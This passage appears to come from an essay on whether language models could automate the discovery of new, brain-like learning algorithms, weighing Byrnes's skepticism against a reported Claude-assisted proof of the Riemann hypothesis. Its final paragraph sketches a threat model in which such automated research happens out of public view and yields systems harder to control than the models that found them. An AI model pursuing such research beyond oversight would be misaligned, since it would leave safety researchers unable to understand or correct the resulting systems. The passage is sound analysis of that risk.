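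The calculation fails if the missing piece is the ability to invent new mechanisms, because automated research would then get stuck at the step where people needed its help. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools in the search, like a programming library, and never to become independent researchers. In 2025, he cited the then-unproved Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite a large reward. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, 17 months later. The proof is some evidence against Byrnes's view, though a computer can check a proof line by line, while the only way to check a new learning algorithm is to train something with it.

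Byrnes also doubts that it matters much who makes the discovery. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that automated research could either speed up the present kind of AI or change the nature of AI, and predicts that it will happen almost entirely out of public view. If language models did find a brain-like method, the resulting systems could still be much harder to control than the models that found it, and safety researchers might have even less time to learn how the new systems work.
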